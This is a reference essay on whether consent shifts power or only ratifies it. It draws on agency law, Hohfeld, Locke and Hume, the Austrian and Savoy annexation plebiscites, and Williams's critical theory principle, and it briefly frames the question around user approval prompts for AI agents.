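# Consent and power: whether saying yes changes who holds power, and whether user approval of AI actions is a real check

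## What consent is, and how it differs from acquiescence and ratification

Consent is an act by which a person permits something that would otherwise wrong them. Patients consent to operations, drivers to searches of their cars, customers to contracts and, on one old theory of government, citizens to the state that rules them. Philosophers and lawyers have written mostly about what makes consent valid. That is a separate question from whether consent changes who holds power or only approves what someone else has already decided, since valid consent can do either.

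The question now comes up with software too. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands, sending messages or buying goods. An approval prompt is a message in which the agent asks its user to allow or refuse a proposed action.

Suppose a patient signs a consent form on the morning of his operation. The hospital booked the theatre three weeks ago, and the surgeon has planned the procedure. The patient's signature may give the surgeon a permission she lacked until then. It may only record a decision the hospital had already made. Or it may make that decision look rightful to his family, to a court if things go badly, and perhaps to the patient himself. The form is the same in each case, and the signature can do more than one of these things.

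### Consent, acquiescence, ratification

A patient acquiesces when he goes along with an operation without having chosen it, often because refusing seems futile or likely to cause trouble. He may sign the form because he thinks the surgeon will operate whatever he says, or because he dreads an argument. In ordinary English, this is easily confused with consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* records a psychological sense of the word, "a state of mind of acquiescence", and a behavioural sense that requires some outward expression. Silence can also be either consent or acquiescence. A. John Simmons, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consent* (1998), counts silence or inactivity as tacit consent only where it amounts to a morally significant choice, in a situation that is clear and free of coercion. By that standard, a patient who sees the needle and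 holds out his arm has consented to the blood test, but one who keeps still because the nurse ignored his first objection has not.

Philosophers disagree about whether consent requires an outward act. Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016), in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, hold that consent is an attitude, which a person can have without telling anyone. Tom Dougherty (2021), in *The Scope of Consent*, holds that it is behaviour that expresses the consent-giver's will. For questions of power, the act is what matters, because a surgeon can't rely on willingness that a patient never expresses.

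Ratification is approval of what somebody has already done or decided. In agency law, which governs people ("agents") who act on behalf of others ("principals"), it means that the principal later adopts an act the agent had no authority to perform. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* quotes the standard American definition, "the affirmance of a prior act done by another", which then takes effect as if the agent had been authorized at the time. If a dealer sells an owner's painting without asking and the owner later approves, the sale binds the owner from the day the dealer made it.

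Deborah DeMott explains in *Ratification* that, for approval to count as ratification, the principal must know all the material facts and the approval must identify the conduct it covers. Her example is *Siener v. Zeff*, a Colorado case in which an attorney settled an injured client's claim for $25,000 without authority and absconded with the money. The client recovered the same sum from the state bar's protection fund, and the insurer argued that by keeping it he had ratified the settlement. The court would not find ratification on those facts without further investigation. The Louisiana Legislature's *Art. 1843. Ratification* (1984) sets a looser rule, under which a person who knows of the obligation and accepts its benefit has tacitly ratified it. Under Justia's *2020 Georgia Code* (2020), ratification cannot be revoked, whereas a patient can withdraw consent at any time before the anaesthetic.

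Ratification sometimes gives the principal a real choice. DeMott compares the principal's position to holding an option. Until the owner of the painting approves the sale, it does not bind him, so he can watch the market and decide late. The right to do so is worth something even if he never uses it. But she also notes that a principal may ratify only because he would lose more by refusing. Some acts also cannot be undone. A patient who wakes to learn that the surgeon took out his appendix as well may approve or object, but the appendix is gone either way. The force of an approval therefore depends on whether a refusal would still change anything when the person is asked, and the approval's timing is a poor guide to that.

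### Power, legitimacy and legitimation

Power, in the ordinary political sense, is the ability to get others to act as one wishes even when they do not want to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* describes it as working entirely through threats and offers, so people can be subject to it without viewing it favourably. Legitimacy is the moral right to exercise power, and it can be weaker or stronger. An army that occupies a territory after a just war may be justified in coercing the inhabitants although they do not owe it obedience, whereas a state with a full right to rule can impose duties that its citizens owe to it.

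Legitimation is whatever leads people to believe that power is rightful, whether or not it is. Writers do not always distinguish between power being rightful and people believing that it is. Max Weber used "legitimate" for authority that people regard as rightful, and Thomas Hobbes thought that any body able to keep public order thereby deserved obedience, which makes the distinction less important. The distinction is still worth keeping, as the hospital example shows. A forged signature on the consent form may satisfy the family and the hospital's lawyers, but it does not give the surgeon the right to operate. The patient's sincere spoken yes does give the surgeon that right, even if there is no witness and it will persuade nobody else.

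### What the patient's yes changes

In *The Moral Magic of Consent* (1996), Heidi Hurd gives the best-known description of what valid consent does. She compares it with a promise, which creates obligations for the person who makes it, whereas consent creates rights for somebody else. She writes that people remove long-standing barriers to others' actions with "but a nod". Philosophers call this kind of ability a normative power. Its holder can change what other people may or must do simply by expressing the intention to change it.

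The terms for describing this come from the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Rights* calls his analysis by far the most widely followed account of the form that rights take. Hohfeld distinguished four positions that are all called "rights". He called the second a privilege, though "liberty" is now the more common term.

| Position | What it means | Before the yes | After a valid yes |
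|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Someone else owes the holder a duty | The patient has a claim that the surgeon not cut him | The claim is gone for this surgeon and this operation |
| Liberty | The holder has no duty to refrain | The surgeon has no liberty to cut | The surgeon has a liberty to operate |
| Power | The holder can alter claims, duties and liberties | The patient can waive his claim | The patient can take the permission back |
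| Immunity | Others cannot alter the holder's position | The surgeon and the hospital cannot waive the claim for him | The same protection covers every claim he has kept |

When the patient exercises his power, his claim and the surgeon's duty lapse together, because they are the same relation described from each party's side. *Overview on the metaphysics of consent* (2019) quotes Schnüriger as saying that the consenter thereby "changes the deontic landscape", meaning the pattern of duties and permissions between the two parties.

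The patient's consent leaves much unchanged. He keeps his claims against other surgeons operating on him, against any other operation, and against carelessness in this one. His consent does not oblige the surgeon to operate, since it gives her only a liberty, which is the absence of a duty to refrain. Nor does it give her any power to alter his other claims. The hospital still controls the timetable, the staff and most of the medical knowledge in the building.

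Hurd (2024), in *The Normative Force of Consent*, sorts theories of consent into eight, six of which treat it as a permission of the kind just described. The other two treat it as a limit on the person who consents, who loses the opportunity to complain later about an act that may remain a serious wrong. On those two accounts, the form in the patient's file protects the hospital from the patient's complaints. On the six permission accounts, consent removes the wrong to the consenter without necessarily making the act right. A surgeon who performs a pointless operation for the fee perhaps does not wrong a well-informed patient who agreed to it, but she may still act badly.

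### When a yes counts, and what it covers

Bioethics usually treats consent as valid only if the person has the capacity to decide, has adequate information, and agrees voluntarily. Simmons's entry adds that the person must intend to change the moral relation between the parties and that what they agree to must be acceptable, so an agreement to become a slave does not bind. How much the person has to understand is disputed. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* argues that they need to understand only that they are giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what they are consenting to.

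Voluntariness is the hardest of these to define. Dougherty (2019), in *Why does duress undermine consent?*, begins with a bully who will smash a victim's glasses unless the victim agrees to a pinch. The agreement is plainly invalid, but a pair of cases counts against the explanation that the threat overpowered the victim's will. In both, a nightclub in serious financial trouble will lose $1,000 in profit unless its owner lets a certain customer into the VIP area. The customer threatens to stop coming in the first case and to spread false rumours in the second. The owner gives in both times, but the consent is valid only in the first case. Since the pressure and the sum are the same, the difference must come from the moral standing of the threat, not the owner's state of mind.

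Dougherty turns this into the Complaint Principle, under which consent is normally invalid when a person gives it only because someone has attached a penalty to refusal, and the person has a legitimate complaint about how the penalty changes the incentives to refuse. The penalty doesn't have to be severe, and no one has to make a threat. A man's reputation for smashing the glasses of people who turn him down is enough.

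The word "normally" allows for an exception. Suppose a bully will smash a woman's vase unless a bystander smashes her teapot, so she asks the bystander to do it. He cannot stop the bully, and she really does want him to smash the teapot given the circumstances, so her request authorises him. If the bully will instead leave her glasses alone once she asks a stranger to pinch her, whether or not the stranger does it, her request authorises nothing, because she does not want to be pinched. Her words are equally clear in both cases, but they express what she wants the other person to do only in the teapot case.

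The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on informed consent considers a doctor who invites her own patient into a study she runs. The patient fears that his care will suffer if he declines, though she hasn't said so. The usual view is that his consent is invalid if the fear is well founded, and many ethicists think it is also invalid if the fear is mistaken but reasonable. Bad alternatives do not invalidate consent by themselves. If only one unpleasant drug can save a very sick man, he has no decent alternative to taking it, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody may give it to him. Enoch (2024), in *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, observes that consent under morally problematic background conditions is everywhere. A theory that treated all such consent as invalid would leave very little valid consent.

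Valid consent also has a scope, which Dougherty defines as the range of actions that a person permits by giving it. Elise Woodard, in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, gives the example of an owner who lends a friend a summer home. Agreeing that the friend may stay leaves open whether the friend may bring a partner or a dog. If the owner says "please, bring your dog" while imagining a golden retriever, the permission still covers the friend's Labrador, because the public meaning of the words outweighs what the owner privately pictured. Dougherty proposes that an act falls within the scope of consent when the evidence sufficiently supports the interpretation that the consent-giver meant to cover it. That evidence includes what is available and anything further that the other party had a duty to collect.

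Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, uses an example to show that the proposal has a strange consequence. A patient agrees to a procedure in faltering English, and at first there is too little evidence that he meant to include a biopsy, so his consent does not cover one. The doctor then looks into the patient's manner of speaking and his grasp of medical terms, and finds that he did mean the biopsy. Under the proposal, his consent now covers it, although he has done nothing in the meantime. Ichikawa prefers to say that the patient consented from the start and that the doctor had a separate duty to make sure. That seems the better account if consent is supposed to be the patient's own act. On either account, someone has to interpret the patient's yes, usually the party who wants to act on it.

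### Where the power lies

With these terms in hand, the argument about consent and power is short.

1. A yes waives only a claim that the person who says it holds.
2. A claim protects its holder only if others respect a refusal.
3. So the patient's control over the operation lies in his veto, that is, in a right to refuse that stops the act when he uses it.
4. To say yes is to leave the veto unused and to give the surgeon a liberty.
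5. So the shift in power came when the patient gained the veto, and his yes may shift nothing.

Suppose one hospital sends patients home if they refuse an operation, and another operates on them anyway. A patient at each hospital willingly signs the consent form and has the operation. An observer who saw only these two patients could not tell the hospitals apart, because the hospitals differ only in what would have happened to a patient who refused.

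The history of medicine fits this picture. *Decorum*, an ancient Greek treatise traditionally attributed to Hippocrates, advises physicians to conceal most things from the patient, and patients presumably went along with treatment then as they do now. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the doctrine of informed consent added a veto that a single non-expert can use even against the will of many expert physicians. A Jehovah's Witness, for example, may decline a blood transfusion even at the risk of his life. Medical practice also sets a much higher standard for consent than for refusal. If a patient refuses a safe and useful operation because he has misunderstood the facts, he has not made an informed choice, but his doctors still may not force it on him.

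The second premise needs care because "power" has two senses here. The patient in the lawless hospital keeps his normative power. His refusal still makes the operation a wrong, and he may sue afterwards. But he lacks power in the political sense, the ability to affect what the staff do. Courts and regulators give normative power some political effect, often late and imperfectly, so respect for refusal comes in degrees. The clearest case is a veto that stops the act.

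A more serious objection is that some acts of consent do create new authority. A principal who appoints an agent gives him more than a liberty, because he can now bind her to contracts, which is a power in Hohfeld's sense. As DeMott points out, her consent may be general enough to cover everything he does on her behalf. An employment contract likewise gives one person the right to direct another. Consent can therefore shift power, but the new authority goes to the person who receives the consent. The giver may gain as well, since an agent lets her do more, but she restrains him only to the extent that she can still refuse a particular deal or dismiss him. This is probably why participants in medical research have the right to withdraw at any point, and why bioethicists disapprove of a patient signing over every decision to his doctor in advance.

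### Five conditions of a genuine check

An approval step can therefore meet the rules for valid consent without restraining anyone. This reference's working test for a real check is whether the approval step meets the following five conditions.

1. Refusal stops the act. This is the second premise of the argument applied to a single request. If the act goes ahead after a no, the question was a courtesy.

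2. Refusal is affordable. The nightclub owner shows why this differs from validity. He consents validly to the customer who threatens a boycott, since customers may take their money elsewhere, but a club that cannot survive the loss has a veto it cannot use.

3. The approver can tell good requests from bad. Validity requires that a person understand what he is agreeing to, which may not be enough to judge it. Researchers who study anonymised health records expose patients mainly to a breach of data security. Few patients could assess that risk reliably, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, so asking each of them may protect them very little.

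4. The party under check controls neither the approver's judgement nor the question. Outright deceit fails this condition, and so may milder things. A doctor can put the hopeful news at both the beginning and the end of a prognosis, every word of it true, and leave the patient more hopeful than the facts would. Whoever words the request also settles much of what a yes will cover.

5. The people who bear the cost are among those who answer. A yes waives only the speaker's own claims, unless others have authorised him to speak for them. Simmons makes the point about founding generations, who could not have had their descendants' authority to consent on their behalf. It holds in the hospital as well, where no signature from one patient permits the surgeon to take a kidney from the man in the next bed.

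## Political consent: Locke's theory and Hume's objection

A state claims authority over everyone in its territory, including people it has never asked. The English philosopher John Locke (1632–1704) held that it can have that authority only if they agree. His *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) starts from the claim that people are by nature free, equal and independent, so nobody can come under another's political power "without his own consent". People who have no government may form a community, but each of them must agree to join. From then on the majority decides, because a community that needed everyone's consent to every decision could never act, since illness and business would keep some members away and the rest would disagree. Members therefore have no veto over particular laws. The only decision each member makes individually is whether to join, so Locke has to show that people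 do agree to join.

Locke cannot rely on the founders' consent to bind later generations, since he holds that a father's agreement does not bind his son. Each person must consent on coming of age, but hardly anyone does so in words. Locke answers that people can consent tacitly. Anyone who has possessions in a country, or uses any part of it, thereby agrees to obey its laws for as long as they do so. A week's lodging is enough, and so is "barely travelling freely on the highway".

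In Locke's theory, tacit consent binds people less than express consent does. A landowner who has consented only tacitly must obey the law while he stays, but he is not a full member of the society and can sell his land and join another country. Only an express promise makes him a full member, and it binds him for life unless the government collapses or expels him. This leads to the odd results that a native who never swore allegiance has the standing of a resident foreigner, and that one who did swear cannot withdraw his consent the way a patient can.

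### Hume's argument

In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776) agrees with Locke that the earliest governments rested on consent. He argues that people are so nearly equal in strength that the first chiefs must have ruled by agreement. But he denies that this early agreement justifies any government that exists now.

1. Almost all governments on record began in conquest or usurpation, without the fair consent of the people.
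2. Even a real agreement among the founders would not bind their descendants.
3. So if today's subjects have consented, they have done it themselves, and most have done nothing that could count except stay.
4. Staying can express consent only if a person thinks the matter depends on his choice, and most people think they were born owing obedience.
5. It also requires that he could leave. A poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages could not.
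6. So staying is not agreeing.

Pomona College's teaching notes on the essay treat the fourth and fifth premises as separate arguments, either of which would be enough.

Hume tests the first premise against the Revolution of 1688, which replaced James II and was the case his readers were proudest of. A majority of some seven hundred men decided the change for nearly ten million people. He says most of the ten million accepted it willingly, but the decision wasn't left to them, and the new government punished anyone who refused to submit. Locke had cited Rome and Venice as states founded by agreement among free men. He had also explained the lack of evidence for other such agreements by replying that history records little about how governments began, just as it records little about the childhood of Xerxes' soldiers, but this explanation isn't evidence that the agreements took place.

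The fourth premise reverses Locke's order of explanation. Hume writes that subjects do consent in a way, but they do so because they believe that long possession has already given the prince his title. On this account, years under the prince's rule help produce that belief. Hume also describes a usurper who holds a country for ten or twelve years with such good discipline that nobody complains openly, although the people detest him. When their old king returns, they receive him with joy. They lived under both rulers in the same way, so if residence is consent, they consented to the usurper as well. Compliance alone proves little here, as with the two hospitals in the previous section.

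In Hume's best-known example, a man wakes on a ship at sea after others carried him aboard in his sleep. He can leave only by leaping into the ocean and drowning. Hume thinks it absurd to say that the man freely consents to the captain's rule by staying on board.

It is less clear why it is absurd to say that the man consents to the captain's authority by staying aboard. One explanation is that he has no real choice, because he must obey or drown. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that soldiers who surrender to avoid slaughter still bind themselves by their promise. Hume held in his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature* that a dangerously wounded man who promises a surgeon a fee must pay it. Another explanation is that somebody wronged the man by carrying him aboard. Being born in a country wrongs nobody, however, so in that case the example would not apply to citizens.

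A better explanation is that the sleeper would stay on the ship whatever he thought of the master's authority. The wounded man, by contrast, makes his promise to get the surgeon's help, and the surgeon can rely on it. Most people who stay in the country of their birth are like the sleeper, since they would stay even if they rejected its government's authority. One reply, in the encyclopedia's entry, is that a resident who benefits from other people's obedience to the law ought to realise that they expect him to obey it too. Perhaps he ought, but then he owes obedience out of fairness, and his consent adds nothing to that obligation.

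Hume calls consent "surely the best and most sacred" foundation of government where it exists. He claims only that it has very seldom existed, so government must have some other foundation too. He argues that people have a duty to obey magistrates because society could not survive otherwise. He sees no gain in tracing this duty to a promise, because we should keep promises for the same reason, that society depends on it, and that reason supports obedience directly.

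### When silence counts

Like Hume, A. John Simmons accepts that few people have consented, but he draws the opposite conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a fuller version of his test for silence, which counts as consent only if everyone understands it that way, people know when and how to respond, and dissent is neither difficult nor very harmful to the dissenter. A board meeting can satisfy these conditions if the chair proposes a date, asks for objections and hears none. None of them holds for Locke's traveller on the highway. He doesn't know that using the road is supposed to express consent, nobody has explained how to use it while withholding consent, and he would have to emigrate to dissent.

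A state that tells people to obey or leave, and announces that staying counts as agreement, already assumes authority over the territory, which is what their consent was meant to establish. Lea Brilmayer compares this to a window washer who swings into a boardroom, proposes a meeting date and asks for objections. The board's silence doesn't commit it to the date, because he has no standing to ask. Locke can reply that the founders' consent created the state's authority and that tacit consent only renews it. But then his argument depends on the founding again, where Hume's historical objection is strongest.

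Simmons concludes that existing states have no right to rule. People should still obey many laws because what those laws require is right anyway, but the state's command alone gives them no duty to obey. Hume thinks such a conclusion refutes the theory that leads to it, because nearly everyone believes they owe allegiance, and he recognises no standard in morals beyond the general opinion of mankind. But he has just explained that belief as a habit people acquire under rulers who took power by force, which makes it poor evidence that those rulers are entitled to obedience.

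### Taking part, and agreements nobody made

Some readers think Locke has a better theory than the one Hume attacked. Layman (2016), in *Two Concepts of Consent in Locke's Political Theory*, concedes that Locke fails if consent has to be a separate act that comes before government. But he finds a second concept in the text, which he calls participatory consent, where consent is a feature of something people do together. He illustrates this with Hume's example of two men who row a boat in agreement although neither has promised anything.

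Layman's main evidence is Locke's treatment of conquest. Locke holds that victory alone gives a conqueror no authority. But he allows that a conquered people may come to live under legitimate government if they have a say in the laws, directly or through representatives, and nobody can take their property without their consent. This is possible even if they never had a choice about belonging to the state. On this reading, consent matters because it protects people from arbitrary power while they live under a government.

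An obvious difficulty is that Locke also accepts hereditary monarchy. Layman answers that even Locke's king needs the consent of the majority to raise taxes, so the people could stop his government by refusing him money. That would give the majority a real veto, but a person who loses the vote has to pay anyway and can hardly be said to have consented. Layman admits that it is hard to explain how one public will can represent each individual.

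Others, including Hanna Pitkin, read Locke as a theorist of hypothetical consent, meaning what people would agree to under suitable conditions. The American philosopher John Rawls also required no act of agreement. He held that a state may impose duties if its reasonable members can accept its basic principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a demanding definition of "reasonable" will exclude many citizens, while a loose one will include people who disagree too much to accept the same principles.

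Suppose some principles do pass. If reasonable people would accept a tax, that is a good reason to think it fair, and it may justify the state in collecting it, but it does not mean that anyone has authorised the state to do so. Similarly, if a dealer sells a painting without asking the owner, the owner has not agreed to the sale, even if he would have accepted the price. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient because he would agree, but only while nobody can ask him. If he wakes and refuses, his refusal settles the matter, however sensible the operation. This exception does not apply to citizens, because a state could ask them.

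David Estlund has tried to close this gap with the example of a plane crash in which a flight attendant takes charge of the rescue and lives depend on the survivors following her orders. Consent to something gravely immoral has no force, so Estlund suggests that a gravely immoral refusal has none either, and that a survivor who refuses comes under her authority as if he had agreed. The encyclopedia answers that a refusal without force leaves the survivor with only whatever duty to help he already had. That seems right. The survivor may be behaving badly, but counting his refusal as consent takes away his veto.

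In *The Preamble in Hume's View*, an essay on what Hume would have made of the American Declaration of Independence, Klein (2026) argues that Hume replaced consent with convention. English speakers all call a cup a "cup" without ever having met to agree on the word. On this reading, government authority rests on the same kind of convention, and one person's dissent does not end it, though mass refusal might. Klein would reserve "consent" for real consent and use "acquiescence" or "assent" for how citizens behave towards rulers. He also calls consent a "dangerous fiction", because the terms of a contract that nobody made are easy to drop or reinterpret.

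The danger is real, but Klein's evidence that Hume saw it is mixed. Klein cites Hume's remark that the consent theory does the people more honour than they deserve. Hume uses that remark to introduce the Romans' gratitude to Augustus, and his point is that people often do not want a choice. Hume's comment on Socrates supports Klein better. Socrates refused to escape from prison because he had tacitly promised to obey the laws, so a theory meant to justify resistance justified submission instead.

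### Votes after annexation

In a plebiscite people answer an explicit question, so nobody has to interpret their silence, but their answer may not decide anything. Two votes on annexation were almost unanimous, though they were held under very different conditions.

German troops entered Austria on 12 March 1938. The Leo Baeck Institute notes that this prevented a plebiscite that the Austrian chancellor, Kurt Schuschnigg, had planned for the next day. Article 1 of the German Reich's law of 13 March reads "Austria is a province of the German Reich", and Article 2 set a plebiscite for 10 April. On 15 March, the *First Decree of the Fuehrer and Reich Chancellor* extended new Reich laws to Austria.

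The German Reich's *Ballot from Anschluss referendum, 10 April 1938* required a single answer to two questions: whether voters agreed with the reunification "enacted on 13 March 1938" and whether they voted for Hitler's party. German History in Documents and Images describes the ballot as having a large circle for yes and a smaller one for no. A propaganda film quoted in *Die propagandistische Vorbereitung der Volksabstimmung* (1988), from DÖW, the archive of the Austrian resistance, told voters that a ballot was invalid unless they put their cross in the "yes" circle. According to DÖW's *The Plebiscite*, 99.73 per cent voted yes, and the authorities had barred between 300,000 and 400,000 Austrians from voting, mainly Jews and known opponents.

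Under Article 3 the majority was to "decide the issue", so formally a no would have counted. But Article 1 took effect before the vote. German law was already in force and German troops were already in Austria, so it is hard to see who would have carried out a no result. Many Austrians probably did want the union, but the count doesn't show how many voted yes out of fear instead.

Savoy, an Alpine territory of the kingdom of Piedmont-Sardinia, is a harder case. Thoral (2026), in *After Vienna*, traces its transfer to secret agreements of 1858 and 1859, in which Piedmont promised Savoy and Nice to Napoleon III of France in return for military help against Austria. The two states signed a treaty of cession on 24 March 1860, and the Savoyards voted on union with France on 22 April. Osborne, in *In Italy, the results of the recent plebiscite in Savoy*, reports 130,533 votes for and 235 against.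 About 97 per cent of registered voters took part.

In the north, voters could also choose "yes and zone", meaning union with France plus a customs-free zone along the Swiss border. They could not choose Switzerland, although 12,062 of perhaps 30,000 northern men had signed a petition to join it. Supporters of Switzerland asked for a separate northern vote but did not get one. Locke's majority rule cannot settle whether they should have, because it applies only within a community that people have already joined, and these voters disagreed about which community to join.

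Opponents alleged fraud, for which Napoleon III's elections were notorious. Thoral thinks the overall result was genuine, citing the lack of evidence of corruption, the active campaign and the size of the majority. The campaign is good evidence because both sides argued openly in newspapers and petitions, but a rigged vote would also have produced a large majority.

Napoleon III promised to give up the annexation if the Savoyards voted no. Nobody can know whether he would have kept his word, though Thoral thinks a no would have made a peaceful annexation difficult. The possibility of a no changed Napoleon's plans before anyone voted. He had been inclined to let Switzerland have the north, but Savoyards who favoured France threatened to vote against any plan that divided their country. He gave up the partition for fear of losing the vote, and offered the customs zone to win over the north.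 In Upper Savoy 47,076 of 47,474 voters chose "yes and zone". France abolished the zone unilaterally in 1919, when it no longer needed the Savoyards' votes for the annexation.

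## Consent produced by the power it is meant to justify

Hume noticed that people who have lived under a prince for years come to believe he is entitled to rule them. If the prince held a secret ballot, they would sincerely vote for him. The objections to the Austrian plebiscite would not apply, because nobody would be voting out of fear and a no vote would count. It still seems wrong for him to justify his rule by their approval if his rule produced that approval. It is hard to explain why, since everyone gets most of their political beliefs from other people.

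### How power can shape the wish to agree

People may obey a ruler because they fear him or expect to gain by it, but the German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) thought that authority depends on their believing he has a right to their obedience. He also thought that rulers help to produce this belief. *Critical Responsiveness* (Rossi 2024) quotes a passage in which Weber describes how privileged groups come to tell a story about their natural superiority, which the people below them accept as long as the distribution of power is stable. Weber did not count this against the rulers, because he wanted to explain why people obey, and a belief explains obedience equally well wherever it came from.

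The Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci (1891–1937), writing in a Fascist prison, wanted to know why workers in western Europe had not overthrown a system that he thought served other people's interests. His answer was hegemony, the leadership a dominant class gains when everyone else comes to see its way of running society as natural and good for all. Schools, churches and newspapers do most of the persuading, and the police deal with those who remain unpersuaded. But Gramsci also thought the dominant class has to make real concessions. A worker whose employer has agreed to a shorter week has some reason to support the system, so it is hard to say how much of his support the system has manufactured.

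Steven Lukes's *Power: A Radical View* (1974) treats producing consent as a form of power. One group may have power over another because it wins open disagreements or keeps the other group's complaints off the agenda. Lukes adds a third dimension, in which it shapes what the others want, so that they have no complaint. He draws on Matthew Crenson's study of two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago passed controls on air pollution in 1949, but Gary, which depended on a single company, U.S. Steel, did so only in 1962, although the company had hardly entered the debate.

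Lukes needs a comparison like this because where the third dimension works perfectly, there is no protest to observe. But the comparison doesn't establish what people in Gary wanted. They may have wanted clean air and kept quiet because they feared for their jobs or thought it hopeless to ask. That would be acquiescence, and U.S. Steel would have had power over what they did without changing what they wanted.

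### Public acts and private motives

David Beetham's *The Legitimation of Power* (1991) looks for consent in what people do, so it does not have to establish what they privately think. Beetham holds that power is legitimate to the extent that it follows the rules, the rules can be justified by beliefs that rulers and ruled share, and the ruled publicly express consent through acts such as swearing an oath or voting. These acts confer legitimacy whatever their motive. If a vassal swears loyalty only to keep his land, his lord can still publicly hold him to the oath.

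Beetham is right about the effect of these acts, which helps explain why Germany held a plebiscite in a country it had already annexed. But his point is mostly about legitimation. Whether the oath gives the lord a moral right depends on why the vassal swore, or at least on what the lord did to make him swear. The oath gives the lord no such right if he threatened to take land that never belonged to him. Self-interest alone doesn't invalidate the oath, since patients also consent to operations out of self-interest.

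In *Toward a Feminist Theory of the State* (1989), the American legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon argues that rape law treats a woman's consent as a free choice between equals, even though men as a group have more money, status and physical force. A woman may go along with sex because refusing would be worse for her, or because she has learned that men expect it of her, and the law then counts her submission as consent.

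If a man has done or threatened something that makes refusing worse for a woman, Dougherty's Complaint Principle already explains why her yes is invalid. But if she has learned to want what he wants, there may be no penalty for her to complain about. MacKinnon's argument doesn't require the conclusion critics have drawn from it, that no woman can consent to sex in an unequal society. That conclusion is hard to believe and would deny women a power they plainly use. In *Rape Redefined* (2016), MacKinnon proposes that the legal test should be whether the accused used force, fraud or coercion, or abused a position of power, trust or dependency. A court would then judge how he used his power and would not have to decide how freely the woman formed her wishes.

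### Williams's critical theory principle

The English philosopher Bernard Williams (1929–2003) held that a state differs from an occupying enemy only if it can offer each of its subjects a justification that makes sense to them. The Spartans offered no such justification to the Helots, the people they had enslaved, so Williams described their relation as internal warfare. However, a regime that controls the schools could meet this demand by teaching its subjects to find its rule sensible. Williams therefore added what he called the critical theory principle, which holds that acceptance of a justification "does not count if the acceptance itself is produced by ..." that the justification is supposed to support.

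An earlier version, in his *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), is narrower. If a person discovers that somebody's power is the *sole* reason she accepts a moral claim, she no longer has a reason to accept it. This version applies to far fewer beliefs, because power helps produce a great many beliefs but is rarely their sole cause.

*Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* (Aytac, 2022) explains the fault as a kind of circular reasoning. Subjects believe the regime is just because its instructors told them so, and they trust the instructors because a just regime appointed them, but they have no independent support for either belief. Rossi compares this to a journal editor who knowingly accepts a referee's report written by the paper's own author. The author may well be right about the paper, and may even be its best critic, but the editor would be reckless to rely on the report.

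The principle can be set out as a test.

1. Name the power, the justification its holder offers for it, and the people who accept that justification.
2. Find out how they came to accept it.
3. Suppose that the holder had never used the power to influence their beliefs, and change as little else as possible.
4. Ask whether they would still accept the justification. If they would not, their acceptance does not count in the power's favour.

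Failing the test means that the holder of power cannot cite people's acceptance as an argument for it. It does not make the power wrongful, since people can accept a true claim for bad reasons and other arguments may support the claim.

### A clear case and a hard one

Suppose a party runs every school, owns every newspaper and imprisons printers who criticise it. It teaches children that it saved the country from famine and that nobody else could feed them. They grow up believing this and sincerely support the party. Few of them would believe it without the schools and the censorship, so their support does not justify the party's power. That holds even if the story is true, because the party arranged for them to believe it either way. Apartheid South Africa comes close to a real example, at least among the people who believed the official stories about ethnic origins. Rossi notes that historical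 and ethnographic evidence easily refuted those stories.

Schooling in a decent democracy is a much harder case. The state compels children to attend, decides what they learn and benefits if they grow up thinking well of it. Newey (2019) points out in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loops* that school also teaches habits of obedience throughout the day, not only in citizenship class. But the same compulsory schooling teaches children Boyle's law, which describes how the pressure of a gas varies with its volume. Most of them would never have heard of the law without school, yet nobody thinks their acceptance of it is worthless. Taken literally, the counterfactual in step 3 therefore rejects well-founded beliefs.

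The test also goes wrong in the other direction. Suppose a regime indoctrinated a man who would have come to support it anyway, because his parents did. He passes the test because he would have accepted the regime without the indoctrination, even though indoctrination is what in fact produced his support. Newey concludes that there is often no clear answer to what people would have accepted without the force, and that which imagined circumstances a person finds relevant will depend on her existing politics.

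These examples seem decisive against the test as a simple counterfactual about the past. Williams's earlier book suggests a better test, in which people ask where their current beliefs came from and whether they can independently assess those who taught them. The counterfactual is then about what they would conclude after asking. A pupil who doubts Boyle's law can seal the end of a syringe, press the plunger and measure. Her teachers also have nothing at stake in how gases behave, whereas a state that teaches its own legitimacy benefits from being believed.

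A citizen who doubts what she learned about her government has no experiment as good as the syringe. In the democracy, she can read newspapers that oppose the government, talk to people from other countries, and see whether governments that lose elections leave office, none of which she could do safely in the one-party state. Her acceptance therefore counts for more in the democracy, though how much more depends on how independent those sources are. Some of the standards she judges them by also came from school.

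Newey calls this difficulty a "power loop". An authority tries to justify its power to its subjects, but the attempt is an exercise of that same power, so it raises the question it was meant to settle. For example, the law might compel citizens to attend a lesson on why they should obey it. Newey thinks one can always ask whether a power loop has made a justification fail, though he does not think it always does. If he is right, the principle is more useful for deciding how much weight to give people's acceptance than for dividing states into legitimate and illegitimate ones.

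### Objections to the principle

One objection is that all beliefs have social causes, including the belief that the critical theory principle is correct. Rossi grants that people often make no mistake in believing what their society teaches about itself, but he answers that some sources deserve more suspicion than others. Children's belief that father knows best is unreliable when a family ruled by the father has drilled it into them. In general, the more unequally a society distributes power, the less anyone should trust the stories that defend that distribution. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but people in an unequal country with a free press may be better placed to examine its myths than people in an equal village without one.

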